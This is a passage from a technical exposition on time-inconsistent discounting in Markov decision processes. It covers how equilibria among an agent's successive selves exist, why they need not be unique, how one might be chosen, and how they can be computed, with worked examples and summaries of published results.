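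Choose n ≥ m such that π_n is in the subsequence and agrees with π before step m. Under π_n, the same change of action gives the self at step t the same extra reward before step m, which is more than g/2, and any loss from step m on is less than g/2. The self would therefore gain by the change, which is impossible because π_n is an equilibrium of the environment cut off at n. So π is an equilibrium.

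Lattimore and Hutter remark that many results in game theory almost prove this theorem. Their case is harder than most because it involves random events and infinitely many players, but the small value of distant rewards makes it easier.

### More than one equilibrium

The proof needs a subsequence because the policies π_n may not converge. For example, suppose an agent with a receding horizon of H = 2 faces the improving offer. If the rewards stop after step 100, the self at step 100 accepts. The self at step 99 waits for the better offer at step 100. The self at step 98 can see only as far as step 99, where the agent will wait, so it accepts. By the same reasoning, the agent accepts at every even step up to 100. If the rewards stop after step 101 instead, it accepts at every odd step up to 101. The policies π_n therefore alternate between these two patterns as n increases, and each pattern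 is the limit of a subsequence.

Both patterns are equilibria of the original environment, and Lattimore and Hutter use them to show that an equilibrium need not be unique. In one, the first self accepts at once for 1/2, while in the other it waits and the second self accepts for 2/3. Both are better than the naive policy, which never accepts.

With a horizon of H steps there are exactly H such equilibria. A self values any later acceptance within its horizon more than accepting now, and gives no value to an acceptance beyond the horizon. It therefore accepts exactly when none of the next H − 1 selves would. Accepting steps can't be less than H apart, and they can't be more than H apart because the self H steps before the end of a longer gap would accept too. So the agent accepts at steps j, j + H, j + 2H and so on, where j is any integer from 1 to H.

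The first acceptance yields j/(j+1), so the best equilibrium for the first self yields H/(H+1), the same as the committed plan. The worst yields 1/2. With H = 1,000, a sophisticated agent may get 1000/1001 or only 1/2, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which.

Lattimore and Hutter state that the equilibrium is unique if no self values any two policies equally. Backward induction proves this when there is a last step, but the claim isn't true in general. Suppose the sliding weights are 1, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. Every self gives a different value to accepting at each step still ahead and to never accepting. But accepting at odd steps and accepting at even steps are both still equilibria, because an offer two steps away is worth less than 0.1 to any self.

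### Choosing an equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter say that how the selves would settle on one equilibrium is a surprisingly neglected question. They see it as another reason to use time-consistent discounting, under which all equilibria have the same value. In the example with H = 2, they suggest that the first self can choose the equilibrium because it moves first, and that it should wait for the 2/3.

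But the second self could reason the same way. Of the two equilibria, it prefers the one in which it waits and the third self accepts for 3/4. The third self would rather wait for 4/5, and so on. If every self chooses its favourite equilibrium, the agent never accepts, just like the naive agent. The first self's choice is useful only if the later selves keep to it. The designer of an artificial agent could choose for all of them by programming in one equilibrium, and no self would then gain by being the only one to depart from it.

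Narayana Kocherlakota proposed a stricter standard in *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996). Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, states it as three conditions:

- The policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.
- It has the same value for the current self after every history.
- No other policy that meets the first two conditions has a higher value.

Without the second condition, a self that faced a low value could switch to the continuation that gave another self a higher one. In one of Kocherlakota's examples, each self picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward in each period is the square root of that period's number times the next period's number. If all later selves pick 0, a self gets no reward whatever it picks, so always picking 0 is an equilibrium. Always picking 1 is also an equilibrium, and it is the one that meets all three conditions.

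This standard suits problems in which every self faces the same situation. It excludes every equilibrium of the improving offer because the offers differ in value. For example, when the agent accepts at odd steps, the selves at steps 1 to 4 expect values of 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 and 5/6.

In some stopping problems, all the selves can agree on which equilibrium to choose. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (Huang and Zhou, 2017) studies an agent that can stop once, for a reward that depends on its current state. It assumes decreasing impatience, meaning that the weight for a delay of i + j steps is at least the weight for i steps times the weight for j steps. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic weights satisfy this. Under mild further conditions, one equilibrium is then at least as good as every other in every state. *Optimal Equilibria for Multi-dimensional Time-inconsistent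 Stopping Problems* (2020) extends this kind of result to continuous time and states with several dimensions.

A receding horizon of H = 2 violates decreasing impatience because it gives weight 1 to a delay of one step and weight 0 to a delay of two. This is why the agent's selves at different times can disagree about which equilibrium is best for the improving offer.

### Stationary policies and randomising

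*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes Markov decision processes with only two states that have no pure equilibrium, that is, no equilibrium without randomising. This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem, because the assumptions differ. The paper considers only stationary policies, which treat a state the same way whenever the agent is in it, whereas Lattimore and Hutter let the action depend on the whole history, and therefore on the time. They also assume finitely many actions, while Bayraktar and colleagues allow a continuum.

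A simpler example from Huang and Zhou shows why the time matters. An agent can stop once, for a reward of 1 in a low state or 2 in a high state. If it waits in the low state, it moves to the high state with probability 1/2 and then remains there. The weight for a delay of one step is 0.75. Suppose that the weight for two steps is 0.2 and that longer delays have negligible weight. In the high state the agent always stops, since waiting can bring at most 1.5. In the low state, its best action depends on what the later selves would do there:

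| Later selves in the low state | Value of waiting now | Best action now |
|---|---|---|
| All stop | 1.125 | wait |
| All wait | 0.85 | stop |
| The next waits, the one after stops | 0.90 | stop |
| Each stops with probability 1/2 | 1.00 | either |

Each self would rather wait if later selves always stop, and would rather stop if they always wait, so neither of the two pure stationary policies is an equilibrium. An agent that can tell the time can instead stop in the low state at odd steps and wait there at even steps, which is an equilibrium. At an even step the next self will stop, so waiting is worth 1.125 and the agent waits. At an odd step the next self will wait, so waiting is worth only 0.90 and the agent stops.

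The existence theorem guarantees an equilibrium of this kind in any finite Markov decision process with an admissible discount. Each policy π_n in the proof can be chosen to depend only on the state and the time, so the limit does too.

Randomising makes a stationary equilibrium possible. If every self in the low state stops with probability 1/2, waiting and stopping both have value 1, so no self has a reason to depart from the policy.

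Bayraktar and colleagues prove that a randomised stationary equilibrium exists for general discount functions whose weights have a finite sum. They assume finitely many states, a continuum of actions, and rewards and probabilities that change smoothly enough with the action. The difficulty is that a self's best action can jump when the later selves change slightly. They therefore add a bonus to each reward, equal to a number λ times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is a measure of how spread out they are. With the bonus, each self has a single best response, in which the probability density of action a is proportional to

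e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the immediate reward for a plus the discounted value of what follows. This response changes continuously with the later selves' policy, so a standard fixed-point theorem shows that some policy is the best response to itself. As λ shrinks to zero, these policies have a limit that is an equilibrium without the bonus.

A geometric discounter doesn't need to randomise, because if two actions are equally good for all its selves, it can always take the first and lose nothing. In an inconsistent agent, one self can be indifferent between two actions while another self cares which one it takes. In the stopping example, a self doesn't care whether it stops in the low state, but an earlier self's decision depends on how likely the later self is to stop there.

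Randomising doesn't solve the problem of choosing an equilibrium, and it can make it worse. With the improving offer and H = 2, suppose the self at each step k ≥ 2 accepts with probability 1 − 1/k². At every step, waiting is then worth exactly as much as accepting, so the first self can accept with any probability. There are therefore infinitely many randomised equilibria in addition to the two pure ones, and each randomised one is worth only 1/2 to the first self.

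### Computing an equilibrium

The existence proof doesn't provide a way to compute an equilibrium. One could solve the environment with the rewards cut off at some late step, but the answer may depend on the cutoff, as it does for the improving offer with H = 2.

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, by Gan and colleagues, gives a proof that leads to an algorithm. The proof assumes that the agent's changing discount factor converges and that there are finitely many states and actions.

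The idea is to find a step after which all the selves agree. For any two policies that depend only on the state, the difference in value is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor, so it is zero either for all factors or for only finitely many. Two policies with different value functions can therefore tie for best at only finitely many factors. In the earlier choice between 100 and 110 one step later, for instance, the policies tie at a factor of 100/110 ≈ 0.91. If the agent's factor converges to a number that isn't one of these, from some step T onwards none of them lies between its current factor and the limit. All the selves from step T onwards therefore have the same optimal policies. Giving them one of these policies fixes their actions, and backward induction from T then determines the actions of the earlier selves.

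Computing an equilibrium can take a very long time. Gan and colleagues prove that it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether some equilibrium begins with a given action when the discount factor stays at γ up to step T and is zero afterwards. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. The problem is hard because T can be written compactly. Writing 1,000,000 takes only seven digits, but backward induction from that step takes a million rounds, and in the worst case no method is fundamentally faster. The hardness disappears if T is a fixed constant.

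With a constant discount factor, by contrast, an optimal policy is also an equilibrium, and known algorithms find one in polynomial time. Time inconsistency alone does not cause this difference. Gan and colleagues prove hardness by a reduction from the problem of planning for T steps with a constant factor and no rewards afterwards, and an agent facing that problem is time-consistent because its weights are a calendar list that ends at T. Constant geometric discounting is easy because a single time-independent policy is optimal for every self.

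Naive planning is also easy in this model, because each self only has to solve a problem with a constant factor.

Approximate equilibria exist under weaker assumptions. In an ε-equilibrium, no self can gain more than ε by changing its own action. Gan and colleagues prove that one exists even if the discount factor converges to a value at which policies tie. To compute it, they find a step after which the factor barely changes, treat the factor as constant from then on, and work backwards from that step. If the limit is below 1 by a known margin, the running time grows with the square of the number of steps before the factor settles. The method is therefore fast when the factor settles early but can take exponential time when it settles late.

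### Policy iteration

Another approach is policy iteration, which starts with a guessed policy, computes every self's best response to it, makes that response the new policy, and repeats. With a constant geometric discount, each round gives a policy at least as good as the last. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, explain that an inconsistent agent has no such guarantee, because it seeks an equilibrium rather than the highest value. The value that the algorithm should approach also isn't known in advance.

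Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, prove that policy iteration with an entropy bonus still converges if the discounting is strong enough. Their theorem concerns discounts that are averages of geometric ones. If ρ is the largest factor in the average, each round multiplies the bound on the error in the values by

θ = ρC_1 / (λ(1 − ρC_0))

where C_0 and C_1 are constants that don't depend on ρ. The theorem requires ρC_0 and θ to be below 1, and the error then shrinks exponentially. Under these conditions there is also only one equilibrium with the bonus.

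The bonus itself changes the problem, so the result is only an approximate equilibrium of the original one. After n rounds, the most that any self can gain by deviating is at most a constant times

λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θ^(n−1) × (the initial error)

up to a factor that depends on the state. More rounds reduce the second term, but only a smaller λ reduces the first, and a smaller λ makes θ larger. For a given discount, λ can't be so small that θ reaches 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee arbitrary accuracy.

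Cao and Wang also give an example with weak discounting in which the algorithm never converges. In state 2, the agent chooses the probability a of moving to state 1, where it stays forever at no cost. Each step in state 2 costs 2 + 4a, which is 2 if the agent is certain to stay and 6 if it is certain to leave. The weight for a delay of k steps is the average of 0.99^k and 0.01^k, and λ is 0.01.

Suppose the current policy almost always leaves. If the agent is still in state 2 at the next step, the discounted cost from that step on is about 3.04. Staying now therefore has a cost of about 2 + 3.04 = 5.04, less than the 6 for leaving, so the new policy almost always stays. But under that policy, the discounted cost from the next step on rises to about 50.8, because an agent still in state 2 will probably remain there for a long time. The best response is then to leave at once, so the algorithm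 returns to the first policy and alternates between the two forever.

An equilibrium lies between them. Without the bonus, a self is indifferent when being in state 2 at the next step means a loss of exactly 4, which happens if the later selves leave with probability about 0.485. The algorithm misses this policy because all the selves change their actions at once, so each responds to a policy that the others are about to abandon. If the agent could not randomize, there would be no stationary equilibrium, but there would be three time-dependent ones, in each of which the agent leaves at every third step.

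The algorithm does converge in Cao and Wang's other numerical example, which has six states, factors of 0.85 and 0.10, and a λ of 2.5. Huang and colleagues prove exponential convergence in continuous time for problems where the agent's actions affect the average direction of change but not the amount of randomness. They too need sufficiently strong discounting when the horizon is infinite. These results offer little help with hyperbolic discounting, the case for which people most often want an equilibrium, because hyperbolic weights are averages of geometric factors all the way up to 1.

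All these methods assume that the agent knows its environment. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns an equilibrium by trial and error, without randomised policies or an entropy bonus. In simulations of two investment problems, the learned policies closely matched the theoretical ones. In the problem with non-geometric discounting, however, the learned policy varied notably more from run to run than it did with geometric discounting.
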